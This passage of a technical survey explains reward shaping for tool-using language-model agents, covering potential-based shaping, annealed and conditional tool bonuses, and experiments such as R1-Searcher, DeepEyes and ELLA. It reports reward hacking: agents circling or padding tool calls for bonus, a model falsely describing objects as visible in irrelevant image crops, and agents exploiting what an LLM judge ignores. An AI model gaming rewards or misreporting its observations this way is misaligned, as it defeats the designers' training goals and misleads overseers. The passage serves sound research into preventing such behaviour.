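
*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, reports that the developers of Kimi K2.5 gradually reduced two such rewards to zero. The model can divide a task among several copies of itself. One reward was for saving time by running the copies in parallel, and the other was for making sure they finished. The developers phased out both so that the model could not gain reward by starting unnecessary copies. The survey notes that the published material lacks the details needed to reproduce the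 method, including comparisons with and without each component.

### Stopping the bonus between training stages

Few experiments directly test what happens when the bonus is removed abruptly. In a clean test, researchers would copy an agent partway through training, continue training one copy with the bonus and the other without it, and compare their calls and task rewards. The closest published experiments divide training into two stages, but they change other things at the same time.

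*R1-Searcher* rewarded search calls only in the first stage of training, which used 350 questions, about 4% of the total. In that stage, a rollout earned 0.5 for including at least one retrieval and another 0.5 for correct formatting. Further retrievals earned nothing. The second stage removed the retrieval bonus and rewarded the model for how closely its answer matched the reference, with a penalty of 2 for incorrect formatting.

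Without the first stage, Llama-3.1-8B never used retrieval. With both stages, it was tested on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents. It answered 74.6% of the questions correctly, as graded by a judge model, while the best earlier method using the same model scored 43.4%.

Retrieval also continued after the bonus ended, and its frequency varied with the task. When the researchers trained another model, Qwen-2.5-7B, on harder questions, it searched more often and its average score on three tests rose from 58.8% to 60.8%. This fits better with the model searching when it lacks information than with it repeating a habit.

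The experiment is good evidence that a short bonus can get an agent to start searching, but weaker evidence about the effect of removing it. No run kept the retrieval reward in the second stage for comparison, and the questions and formatting rules changed when the bonus ended. All four test sets consist of questions that require several facts, so they would not reveal whether the agent also searches when it already knows the answer, which is when constant searching does harm in the search example.

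In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026) compared two-stage training with training on a combined reward. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model to zoom, rotate, flip and draw on images. For the first 200 steps, the model earned rewards for using the tools accurately, such as zooming in on the right object, and none for answering questions. The tool rewards then stopped, and for the next 200 steps the model was rewarded only for correct answers and formatting. It kept calling tools, and typically called them more often as this second stage went on.

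Giving the model the tool and answer rewards together worked less well than the two-stage version, which scored higher on nine of 11 tests. The gap was widest on documents that the researchers had rotated or flipped, where the two-stage version scored 77.3 and the combined version 58.1. Dong and colleagues report that models trained on both rewards at once often fell back on reasoning in text.

This result supports separating the rewards, but the benefit may have come from the early practice without an answer reward rather than from ending the tool reward later. The tool reward was also much more informative than a flat bonus, because a badly aimed zoom earned less than a good one. The model therefore entered the second stage already able to use its tools well, and they were obviously useful on rotated documents.

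### Keeping the bonus out of the main agent's reward

An older approach avoids having to remove the bonus by never giving it to the agent that the designer wants to keep. Huang and Ontañón trained two agents together in μRTS, a simplified strategy game in which players gather resources, build units and fight. An auxiliary agent learned from a shaped reward, while the main agent learned only from the task reward. At first, the auxiliary agent chose 95% of the actions and the main agent learned from the results. That share then fell gradually to zero, leaving the main agent in control. Because the main agent's reward never included a bonus, its critic did not have to adjust to losing one.

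The researchers ran every method ten times on three tasks. These are the average task rewards, with one point for each attack or combat unit in the first two tasks, and a match result between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win:

| Training method | Attacking | Producing combat units | Beating a weak opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 3.30 | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| Shaped reward | 10.00 | 9.57 | 0.08 |
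| Guidance, short handover | 11.00 | 9.48 | −0.05 |
| Guidance, long handover | 11.00 | 6.96 | 0.52 |

The agent trained on the shaped reward learned useful skills but not how to win matches. The reward was 7 for each combat unit and only 5 for winning, so the agent gained more from building another unit than from ending the game. In one recorded match, it had not won after 6,000 time steps. An agent trained with the long handover was about to win after 440 time steps.

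On the unit-building task, the shaped and guided agents had similar task rewards. Their shaped rewards were also similar, according to the interactive report on *Action Guidance* that Ontañón co-wrote. But the shaped agent gathered all the available resources before producing any combat units, while the guided agent with the short handover did both at once. In a recorded pair of games, the guided agent had three units by step 890 and the shaped agent by step 1,410. A real opponent could have attacked in between, but neither reward measured that risk.

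The better handover length depended on the task. With the short handover, performance on the unit-building task dropped visibly between one and two million training steps, as the main agent took control and stopped gathering everything first. Performance then recovered as the agent learned a better strategy, so a fall after guidance ends can be temporary. The long handover left the main agent with the auxiliary agent's habit of gathering first. On the hardest task, however, the long handover worked, while the short one did no better than training without guidance.

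The method's best match result also depended on an additional technique, skipping updates from batches with no reward. Without it, the long handover averaged 0.11 instead of 0.52. Results varied widely between runs, and the experiments used a small game and agents far simpler than today's language models. The experiments show a way to avoid removing the bonus, but they don't test the effect of removing it, because no shaped agent continued training after its bonus ended.

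### A rewarded habit that outlasted its source

A model can retain a rewarded habit even in situations where the reward never applied. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company's GPT-5 models began mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their answers. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 and increased again with GPT-5.4.

OpenAI traced much of the habit to "Nerdy", an optional personality for ChatGPT. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of those that mentioned goblins, so a Nerdy response was about 80 times as likely to mention them as any other response. OpenAI had trained the personality with a reward meant to encourage a playful style. In 76.2% of the datasets the company checked, this reward scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problems without those words.

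The reward applied only when the model was instructed to be Nerdy, but during training, creature words increased by almost the same proportion without those instructions. A change in shared weights would have this effect. Adding the same amount to a rare word's logit in every context multiplies its probability by about the same factor everywhere. The weight w in the earlier two-weight model, which sets how often the agent searches on all questions, works the same way.

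The habit could also survive through training data. OpenAI fine-tuned later models on text generated by earlier ones, and it found many examples containing goblins and gremlins in the data for GPT-5.5. A new model can learn the habit from such examples even if its own reward doesn't favour it. Similarly, if an agent called a tool on every task and a designer used its rollouts as worked examples for the next model, that model could learn to do the same.

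OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and creature words became less common in GPT-5.4's answers. That drop followed the end of the personality's instructions, so it does not show that the model had unlearned anything. OpenAI also removed the reward responsible for the creature words and filtered them from its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding product to suppress these mentions.

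The episode therefore doesn't isolate the effect of removing a reward. OpenAI doesn't say how much of GPT-5.5's training still included the old reward or the affected data, or compare it with a version trained without them. The reward also came from a system that scored style, and nobody had intended it to favor creature words. An explicit bonus for tool calls is easier to find and switch off, but the designer would still need to check the data and earlier models used in the next training run.

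## Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

A designer can keep an extra reward if it never changes which policy is best. Potential-based shaping is the standard way to build such a reward, and the reasoning behind it explains why the simulated cyclist mentioned earlier learned to ride in circles.

### The bicycle

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a distant goal. They rewarded the agent for moving towards the goal but did not penalise it for moving away. Like the soccer robot that vibrated beside the ball, the agent collected the reward repeatedly, in this case by riding in circles. It earned the reward on the half of each lap that took it towards the goal and lost nothing on the other half.

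Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0.01 for each metre it moves closer to the goal. It can then earn about 0.1 per lap by riding in a circle ten metres across, and it can repeat this indefinitely. If the designer also subtracts 0.01 for each metre the agent moves away, the rewards over each lap add up to zero, because the total depends only on where the agent starts and finishes.

### The theorem

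A potential Φ generalises this idea by assigning a number to every state, such as how close the agent is to its goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the discounted change in potential:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng and colleagues proved that adding F to the task reward leaves the set of best policies unchanged, whatever numbers the designer chooses for Φ. The proof adds up the shaping rewards over a rollout of N steps:

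[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel in a telescoping sum. If the potential is zero when the rollout ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent's actions can't change it.

The same calculation works from any later state. Shaping therefore lowers Q(s, a) by Φ(s) for every action in that state and lowers V(s) by the same amount, so the advantage of each action doesn't change. This is true for any policy, not only the best one.

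The potential must be zero at the end of each episode. Otherwise, because the agent can influence where it finishes, it could gain reward by ending in a state with high potential. Forbes and colleagues credit this condition to a 2017 paper by Marek Grześ.

In the search example, a designer could set the potential to 0.3 once the search results contain the missing fact, and to zero otherwise. Without discounting, one rollout might go like this:

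| Step | Potential before | Potential after | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search finds nothing useful | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Search finds the fact | 0 | 0.3 | +0.3 |
| Search repeats the last query | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Agent answers, rollout ends | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |

The total is zero, the same as for a rollout with no searches. A flat bonus of 0.3 per call would have added 0.9.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any shaping reward without this form changes the best policy in at least one possible task, though it may be harmless in a particular task. In the search example, a flat bonus of 0.1 does not have this form, but it is within the safe range. The same bonus would change the best policy in a task where some searches lowered success by only 0.05.

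A designer who knows more about the task can therefore change the reward in more ways without changing the best policies. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse et al., 2022) characterises all such changes for a given task, and potential-based shaping covers only some of them.

### Why a bonus for each call does not qualify

A flat bonus is not potential-based, as is most obvious when an action doesn't change the state. For example, if a search returns nothing and the state stays the same, potential-based shaping without discounting adds no reward, but a flat bonus still adds the full amount.

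A language model never returns to exactly the same state, because each call adds text, so most of a flat bonus can be expressed as a potential. If the potential is 0.05 times the number of searches so far, each search adds 0.05 to the reward. A flat bonus lets the agent keep this reward, but a potential must return to zero at the end, so an agent that has made 30 searches loses 1.5 on its last step, whether it answers or runs out of turns.

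With the charge, searching 30 times without answering earns a total of 0, and answering correctly after three searches earns 1. With the flat bonus, the same two rollouts earn 1.5 and 1.15. Potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), a general method from Forbes and colleagues, applies this principle to rewards that encourage exploration. The agent collects the extra reward during the rollout and gives it all back at the end. In two small grid worlds, PBIM and a more general version kept agents from settling on poor policies, and in some cases made training faster.

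### Potentials that depend on the action

A state potential can reward an agent for having found a fact, but it can't directly recommend searching over answering. In 2003, Eric Wiewiora, Garrison Cottrell and Charles Elkan extended the method to potentials that depend on both the state and the action. Their "look-ahead" version gives the agent

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

where a′ is the next action. The sum still telescopes, but now it leaves −Φ(s, a), which depends on the action the agent is choosing. An advised action with a potential of 0.3 therefore looks 0.3 worse than it is. Suppose the designer gives searching a potential of 0.3 and answering a potential of zero:

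| Kind of question | True outcome gap | With a flat bonus of 0.3 | With an action potential of 0.3, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search helps | +0.4 | +0.7 | +0.1 |
| Search hurts | −0.2 | +0.1 | −0.5 |

Without a correction, advising the agent to search makes it search less. An agent that chooses actions by comparing learned Q-values can correct this by first adding Φ(s, a) back to each value.

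*Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning* (Xiao, Ramasubramanian and colleagues, 2019) works out the correction for policy gradients. REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method, weights each action by the return that followed it, after the rollout ends. Adding the potential back to that return restores the original return exactly, so the agent learns as if it had received no advice.

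An algorithm with a critic can make use of the advice. Xiao and colleagues train the critic on the shaped reward, but add Φ(s, a) to the estimate used to update the policy:

r + γΦ(s′, a′) + γV(s′) − V(s)

Until the critic has learned the shaped reward, the next action's potential affects the update. Once the critic is accurate, its prediction V(s′) is lower by the average potential of the next action, which cancels the effect on average.

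A "look-back" version needs no correction. It gives the agent an extra reward of Φ(s, a) − Φ(s₋, a₋)/γ, where s₋ and a₋ are the previous state and action. The agent receives the potential of an advised action immediately and loses it one step later. The only remaining term comes from the previous step, which the current action can't change. In a task that ends, the designer must also cancel the potential of the last action.

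Xiao and colleagues tested look-back and look-ahead advice on a ten-by-ten grid where the agent had to jump over a puddle, and each jump had a 20% chance of success. With look-back advice, the agent learned to reach the goal in about 25 episodes, compared with 125 without advice. Look-ahead advice helped at first, but the agent took about as long overall as it did without advice. Xiao and colleagues suggest that poor estimates of the next action made some good actions look bad.

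Their second test used a car too weak to drive straight up a hill. It must roll back and forth to build up momentum, and using the engine costs reward, so agents often learn to stay at the bottom. They ran each method ten times:

| Shaping | Runs that learned to reach the goal |
|---|---|
| None | 1 of 10 |
| State potential, higher nearer the goal | 2 of 10 |
| Action potential, look-ahead | 4 of 10 |
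| Action potential, look-back | 10 of 10 |

The state potential was misleading because the car has to move away from the goal to gain momentum. Shaping left the best policy unchanged, but most agents never found it. The action potential favoured pushing in the direction the car was already moving, which is close to the solution. The difference between two and ten successes therefore reflects both better advice and a different kind of potential. The two action potentials contained the same advice, so the difference between four and ten is better evidence for look-back.

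Xiao and colleagues also proved that when training converges, the gradient of the task reward is small if the critic's error is small. This doesn't guarantee that the agent has found the best policy, because the gradient can also be near zero for a policy that leaves the car at the bottom of the valley.

### The price of invariance

A correctly applied potential leaves every true advantage unchanged, so in the search example the average outcome gap is still −0.02 and the expected gradient still makes searching less likely. A flat bonus can keep the agent searching only because it changes the advantages.

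With GRPO, a state potential usually has no effect. Every rollout in a group starts from the same prompt, so without discounting, shaping adds the same constant, −Φ(s₀), to each total reward. Subtracting the group's mean removes the constant, and the standard deviation doesn't change. If all the rollouts fail, their advantages are still zero, however large the potential.

This cancellation works only if the shaping reward and the total use the same discount. If the shaping reward uses γ = 0.99 but the algorithm adds up rewards without discounting, the agent loses 1% of the potential of each intermediate state. An agent that finds the fact and then passes through ten states that each have a potential of 0.3 loses 0.03. In a group where every answer is wrong, GRPO can amplify that small loss into a large advantage for rollouts that never found the fact.

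Potentials are more useful when the algorithm assigns credit to individual steps. If it weights each action by the return that follows, shaping subtracts Φ(s) from that return. This has the same effect as subtracting a baseline, so it reduces noise in the gradient estimate if Φ(s) is close to the true value of the state.

With a critic, a potential can also change the direction of early updates. Suppose the critic predicts zero everywhere at the start of training, and the potential rises by 0.3 when a search finds the missing fact. The one-step advantage of that search is +0.3, even in a rollout that ends with a wrong answer. The agent gets useful feedback long before it can answer reliably. As the critic learns the shaped reward, its predictions fall by Φ(s) in each state, and the one-step advantage becomes

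r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)] = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The potential has cancelled out, so its guidance lasts only until the critic catches up.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that an agent that learns Q-values with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped agent whose initial Q-values include the potential. The potential therefore acts as an initial guess, which the agent can correct through experience. Xiao and colleagues note that this equivalence can fail with neural networks, because gradient descent is sensitive to its starting point.

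The ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy. The shaped value of every state under that policy is then zero, so a critic that starts at zero is already correct. Ng, Harada and Russell suggested this choice, but a designer who already knew those values would have little need for training. In practice the potential is a rough estimate, and a bad one can slow learning even though it doesn't change the best policy.

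### Turning any advice into a potential

Writing a rule such as "searching is worth 0.3" is often easier than assigning a potential to every state. In 2015, Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed dynamic potential-based advice, which learns a potential from any such rule. The potential is a second value function that learns to predict the negative of the rule's future rewards, and changes in this potential provide the shaping reward. They claimed that if the potential starts at zero, the agent can recover the best policy without any correction.

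Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, showed that this claim is false. (Harutyunyan was also an author of this paper.) The quantity that biases each Q-value is the current potential, not the initial one, so starting at zero doesn't remove the bias. The flaw is easy to see once the potential has settled. On average it then satisfies Φ(s, a) = −b(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′), where b is the reward that the advice gives for the action. Rearranging this gives

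γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = b(s, a)

The shaping reward therefore equals the advice. If the advice gives a bonus of 0.3 for every search, the agent ends up training with that bonus.

The original experiments had used only good advice, so the problem had not appeared. Behboudian and colleagues gave an agent in a two-by-two grid a reward of 1 for moving away from the goal. With dynamic advice, the agent never converged to the best policy, even when they increased its exploration. Adding back the current potential fixed this, but the agent then learned more slowly with good advice than with none. The potential grew more negative during training, so adding it back subtracted more than the earlier shaping rewards had added, which discouraged the actions that the advice favoured.

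Policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES) does not change the reward. The agent learns Q-values from the task reward and separately learns the long-term value of following the advice. When choosing an action, it adds the two, multiplying the advice value by a weight that falls steadily from 1 to 0. This resembles annealing a bonus, but the Q-values for the task never include the advice. Once the weight is zero, the agent acts on the task reward alone, so it can still reach the best policy if it has enough training left.

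Agents using PIES overcame bad advice in the two-by-two grid and learned faster with good advice in a 20-by-20 grid and a pole-balancing task. However, the researchers tuned how quickly the advice faded. In the small grid, bad advice faded over five episodes and good advice over 50. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good can't tune the period this way. The agents also chose actions by comparing Q-values, so their behaviour changed as soon as the weight on the advice fell. A policy gradient agent whose policy had saturated while following advice would still have to reverse its logits.

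### Taking the bonus back only after success

Taking back every bonus at the end of a rollout removes the guidance from failed attempts, where an agent that rarely succeeds needs it most. *ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) therefore takes the bonus back only if the agent completes its task. It trains agents to follow instructions in a grid world, such as "put the purple ball next to the blue key". The agent earns a bonus for completing a simpler task that seems relevant, such as going to the purple ball. One model, trained on examples, detects when the agent has completed a simple task, and another learns which simple tasks the agent tends to complete in successful rollouts.

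ELLA limits the bonus in three ways:

- Each simple task earns the bonus at most once per rollout, so the agent can't repeat it for more reward.
- If the agent succeeds, the last step subtracts all the bonuses, adjusted for discounting, so the return is the same as without shaping.
- The bonus is small enough that even a failed rollout that collects every bonus earns less than the slowest success by the best policy.

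The last condition holds if the bonus is below γᴴr/n, where r is the final reward, H is the step limit and n is the number of simple tasks. Unlike a state potential, this scheme can affect how whole rollouts compare, because a failed rollout that made progress keeps its bonus.

The guarantee assumes that the best policy can reliably solve the task, which isn't true in the search example. With one possible bonus, a final reward of 1 and no discounting, the condition permits a bonus of 0.6 for searching. On questions where search hurts, searching then earns 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84, because the agent keeps the bonus when it answers incorrectly. Answering without a search earns 0.8, so the bonus changes the best policy.

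Mirchandani and colleagues trained agents with PPO on six types of instruction, with three runs for each. ELLA learned faster than PPO alone on four of them, including one where the agent had to find a key of the right colour before it could open a door. ELLA made no difference on a set of tasks that were barely harder than the simple ones. It helped only slightly on the hardest set, which had more than 1.5 million possible instructions, because the agent rarely saw the same one twice and could not learn which simple tasks were relevant. The model that detected completed tasks also needed 15,000 positive and negative examples for each simple instruction.

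### Adjusting the bonus with a critic

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ADOPS, a method that lets the total extra reward depend on the agent's actions, which potential-based shaping rules out. ADOPS trains one critic on the task reward and another on the extra reward. If the task critic's estimate for an action is below the policy's average, ADOPS reduces the extra reward just enough to keep the action below average overall. If the estimate is average or better, ADOPS raises the extra reward whenever the action would otherwise fall below average overall.

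In the search example, a bonus of 0.3 gives harmful searches an advantage of +0.05 at p = 0.5. ADOPS would cut the bonus on those questions until the advantage was slightly negative. After the second critic had adjusted to the smaller bonuses, the bonus would settle just below the harm of 0.2. Useful searches would keep the full 0.3.

This assumes that the task critic can tell the two kinds of question apart. If it can't, the bonus falls to just below 0.02 on every question. That would nearly cancel the average harm and hold the search rate roughly steady, giving the agent time to learn which searches help. But ADOPS corrects only the sign of an advantage. A harmful search whose advantage is barely below zero produces almost no gradient, so the agent may keep making it for a long time.

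Forbes and colleagues proved that ADOPS preserves the best policies if the critics are accurate and training doesn't settle on a policy that changing a single action would clearly improve. Critics are usually inaccurate early in training, so they also tested a version called ADOPES, which phases in the adjustment.

They tested the methods on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game where an agent that explores at random almost never scores. The extra reward came from random network distillation, which rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states. The older methods for preserving the best policy all ended with lower scores than this exploration reward on its own:

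- PBIM never scored a point. It delays the whole repayment until the end and must divide it by the accumulated discount. With γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, that multiplies the earliest rewards by about 23,000 (a calculation, not a figure from the experiment).
- A related method that takes back each reward after a fixed delay worked best with a delay of one step, but still scored significantly lower than the exploration reward alone.
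- PIES did well at first, then declined as the exploration reward approached zero halfway through training, and never recovered. Its final difference from the exploration reward alone was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059).

Every version of ADOPS scored significantly higher than PIES. ADOPES also beat the unadjusted exploration reward, but the evidence was weaker (p = 0.038), especially since the researchers compared several versions. Most methods had 20 runs, while each form of PBIM had only one.

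The decline of PIES shows that an agent can still depend on an extra reward late in training, after a fixed schedule has removed it. The experiment used one game and a reward for exploration, so it doesn't show how well ADOPS would handle a bonus for tool calls. A designer using GRPO would also have to train two critics to use ADOPS.

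## Paying for the action only when it helps

A conditional bonus rewards an action, such as searching, only when the agent also completes the task. The agent can't earn it by searching until it runs out of turns, and a search that makes the answer wrong earns nothing. But the agent still gets the bonus for any search before a correct answer, even one that made no difference.

### What the condition changes

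Suppose a correct answer earns 1, plus a bonus b if the agent searched at least once. If the agent succeeds at a rate s with search and u without it, searching earns s(1 + b) on average and not searching earns u. The bonus makes a harmful search worthwhile when

b > (u − s) / s

On questions where search hurts, 0.6(1 + b) exceeds 0.8 once b is above 0.33. For a flat bonus, the limit is 0.2.

Most of that improvement comes from giving the bonus less often. The agent receives a conditional bonus of 0.33 on 60% of harmful searches, which averages about 0.2 per search, the limit for a flat bonus. The lower end of the safe range also rises. An agent that searches equally often on all questions gets 63% of its searched questions right, so the bonus must exceed 0.02/0.63, or about 0.032, to keep its use of the tool from declining. The safe range is therefore 0.032 to 0.33, compared with 0.02 to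 0.2 for a flat bonus. In both cases the upper limit is about ten times the lower one, so the designer has little extra room for error.

The condition also makes the bonus slightly favor useful searches, which earn 0.7b on average, over harmful ones, which earn 0.6b. This matters much more when harmful searches nearly always ruin the answer. If a search lowered success from 80% to 10%, a conditional bonus would have to exceed 7 to make it worthwhile, while a flat bonus would only have to exceed 0.7.

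A bonus inside the safe range can still make harmful searches more common early in training, as a flat bonus did. This happens in the two-weight model with a conditional bonus of 0.3, where the gradient is about +0.042 on w (how often to search) but only +0.033 on v (when to search).

### Easy questions pay best

The expected bonus is b times the success rate with search, so it is largest on questions the agent already answers well. These are calculated values for a bonus of 0.3:

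| Question | Success without search | Success with search | Outcome gap | Expected bonus | Gap plus bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search helps | 0.30 | 0.70 | +0.40 | 0.21 | +0.61 |
| Search hurts | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.18 | −0.02 |
| Easy, search pointless | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.285 | +0.285 |
| Easy, search slightly harmful | 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.05 | 0.27 | +0.22 |
| Hard, search useful | 0.05 | 0.15 | +0.10 | 0.045 | +0.145 |

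The pointless search on an easy question gets about twice the net reward of a search that triples the success rate on a hard one. This is consistent with the behavior of the visual agent described earlier, which made more tool calls on questions it could already solve when it received a bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that included a tool call.

GRPO makes the problem worse. When all eight rollouts fail, none receives a conditional bonus, so GRPO has nothing to amplify, as it would with a flat bonus. But it still amplifies the bonus when all eight succeed and only some of them searched. At a success rate of 95%, about 66% of groups are all correct. That share grows as the agent improves, so the push towards pointless searches grows too.

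Giving the bonus for each call instead of once per rollout also brings back padding. Take the earlier agent that succeeds 70% of the time after three searches and loses one percentage point with each further search. With a conditional bonus of 0.05 per search, its expected reward is 0.70 × 1.15 = 0.81 if it answers after three searches. The expected reward peaks at 1.08 after 26 or 27 searches, when the success rate is below 50%. The agent has to attempt an answer to get the conditional bonus, but it can still make too many calls first.

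### DeepEyes

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepEyes*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to zoom in on parts of an image, without first fine-tuning it on worked examples. The model earned rewards for accuracy and formatting, plus a bonus if its answer was correct and it had zoomed at least once. They used GRPO for 80 iterations with 16 rollouts per question, and compared this bonus with two alternatives. HR-Bench tests small details in very large images:

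| Reward for zooming | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4 | 53.4 | 55.4 |
| Any zoom | 87.4 | 72.1 | 71.8 |
| Zoom with a correct answer | 90.1 | 75.1 | 72.6 |

Without a bonus, the model soon stopped zooming. With the unconditional bonus, it kept zooming at a low, steady rate and didn't spam the action. The conditional bonus gradually increased how often the model zoomed. Zheng and colleagues don't give the size of the bonus, so these results are hard to relate to the thresholds above.

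The conditional bonus beat the unconditional one by 0.8 to 3.0 points. The comparison with no bonus is harder to interpret. The model trained without a bonus stopped zooming and scored 15 points below the model before training on HR-Bench 4K. The lack of zooming can't explain a drop that large, because a separate model that learned from the same data using only text scored 75.4, matching the full method and beating the no-bonus model by 22 points. On HR-Bench 8K, the text-only model scored 12 points below the full method, which is better evidence that zooming helped.

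Zheng and colleagues also tried to keep easy questions out of the training data. They removed questions that the original model always or never answered correctly. For questions about fine detail, they kept only those the model could solve when given the right part of the image. But they filtered the data only once, before training, and questions become easier as the model improves.

A later audit suggests this happened. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* that DeepEyes zoomed on more than 94% of questions. Access to the zoom tool raised its accuracy on HR-Bench 8K by only 1.4 points and lowered it on V*. When they repeated the training, accuracy on V* without the tool rose from 71.9% to 83.3%. This means much of what the model learned didn't depend on zooming.

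The model's output also came to depend less on what the images showed. Zhao and colleagues replaced its first zoomed image with a random part of the picture that did not contain the relevant object. The model's output falsely described the object as visible in 51.7% of these images early in training and in all of them by the end.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the constant zooming to training questions that the model could answer without it. A conditional bonus would also encourage zooming on those questions, but they didn't repeat the training without the bonus, so its contribution is unknown. Constant zooming doesn't require such a bonus, since Pixel Reasoner also zoomed on more than 94% of questions, although its bonus dropped to zero once 30% of rollouts used a visual operation.

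Their own method changes both the questions and the reward. During training, it selects questions on which showing the current model the correct part of the image raises its accuracy by a set margin. It also pays extra for correct answers without zooming, but only when the other rollouts show that the model can answer that question reliably unaided. They fine-tuned the model on 1,000 examples, then trained versions with and without each part:

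| Training | Responses that zoomed by the end | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|
| Question selection and reward for not zooming | 88.8% | 77.3 |
| Question selection only | 99.4% | 74.8 |
| Reward for not zooming only | under 1% | 71.5 |
| Neither | 98.3% | 71.9 |

In the third row, rewarding inaction had the opposite effect to an action bonus and eliminated useful calls along with pointless ones. The model with both parts scored 71.5 with its tool disabled, so zooming added almost six points. On V*, however, it scored 90.1, as did the versions in the second and fourth rows, so the benefit seems to depend on how much the test requires zooming.

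### A gate on several rewards

Verma applied the same principle to a whole set of behavioural rewards after his search agent's summed reward rose while its accuracy fell. He measures correctness with F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the words of the answer match the reference. The new reward is

R = F1 + F1 · σ(F1) · B

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), and B combines the grounding reward and the three penalties from his earlier reward. The multiplier on B, which he calls a gate, is 0 when F1 is 0, about 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and 0.73 when F1 is 1. A well-grounded wrong answer therefore earns nothing for its grounding.

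Policy gradient algorithms never differentiate the reward; they only multiply the gradient of the policy by it. Verma argues that a smooth gate produces more stable updates than a yes-or-no condition because it keeps the reward differentiable, but differentiability makes no difference to these algorithms. The smooth gate can still help because it gives partly correct answers different rewards, which lets the algorithm rank them. Multiplying B by F1 alone would do this too, since σ(F1) only varies between 0.5 and 0.73.

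He completed four comparisons with the full method, which also includes Clip-Cov, the technique he used to control entropy:

- With only the F1 reward, training collapsed, as described earlier.
- With the components added together and no gate, training survived but performance was worse and declined.
- With the gate but without Clip-Cov, training survived, but performance fluctuated and got worse on questions that need several facts.
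- With a fixed gate, performance was the worst of the versions with a changed reward structure.

Training without the gate did not collapse in this comparison, and Verma concludes that the gate improves learning but isn't needed to prevent collapse. The evidence for individual components is weaker. The run without the grounding reward ran out of memory around step 618, he paused the run without the search penalty around step 250, and he had not started the run without the repetition penalty. The final agent's overall accuracy is also uncertain, because two tests with 500 questions per dataset gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%.

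The collapse with F1 alone shows that tying all reward to correctness is not enough to keep training stable. Verma thinks the extra components helped because they push the policy in different directions and don't all stop providing a training signal at once. A simpler explanation for group-based training is that when every answer in a group has the same F1, the other components can still distinguish the rollouts and produce a gradient. With the gate, this works only if the answers are at least partly right.

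If almost every answer has an F1 of zero, the gate shuts off all the behavioural rewards, and the agent has nothing to learn from. Verma recommends starting with worked examples, partial credit or easier questions in that case. The gate also shuts off the penalties, so a wrong answer gets a reward of zero whether the agent searched once or 30 times, and nothing discourages repeated searching on questions it can't answer.

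### Asking another model whether a call was necessary

The rewards so far depend on the final answer, which doesn't show whether a particular call mattered. In *Spurious Tool Use*, a model learned to search on mathematics questions that carried a misleading tag. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5 Nano the question, the type of tool and the text sent to the tool, and had it judge for each call whether a competent model could answer correctly without the tool. The agent lost 0.5 for each call judged unnecessary and earned nothing extra for necessary calls.

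With the tag that resembled a web index entry, the penalty almost eliminated searches on GSM8K, and accuracy rose from 83.0% to 92.8%. The untrained model scored 86.6% on the same tagged questions, so part of the improvement was regaining accuracy lost in training. On harder mathematics questions, the search rate fell from 22.6% to zero, and accuracy rose by 1.8 points.

These runs lasted only 30 steps, and Yang and colleagues report results with the judge for mathematics questions only. An agent that stopped searching altogether would also do well on that test. They do not report whether the agent still searched on the factual questions where it needed to.

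A penalty of 0.5 is large compared with the benefit of many useful calls. In the search example, searching raises success by 0.4 on questions where it helps. If the agent needs three searches to get that benefit, the expected penalty exceeds the benefit once the judge wrongly rejects more than about 27% of them. Some of these mistakes come from the question the judge is asked. A weak model may need Python for arithmetic that a competent model could do unaided, but the judge would still call the use of Python unnecessary.

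The agent can also exploit what the judge ignores. The judge is instructed to assess whether the question requires the tool, not whether the input looks reasonable. If a factual question requires search, a nonsensical query or one repeated for the tenth time can count as necessary. The agent receives neither a reward nor a penalty for these calls.

### Comparing attempts with and without tools

A designer can also measure whether the agent needs a tool by making it try without one. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Learning When Not to Act* with a method called EAPO. In each group of 16 rollouts, the model must answer without tools in at least two. For those rollouts, EAPO instructs the model not to use tools and disables any call it tries to make.

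This solves one of the problems that keep an agent using the tool constantly, because every group now includes answers produced without the tool, which GRPO can compare with the rest.

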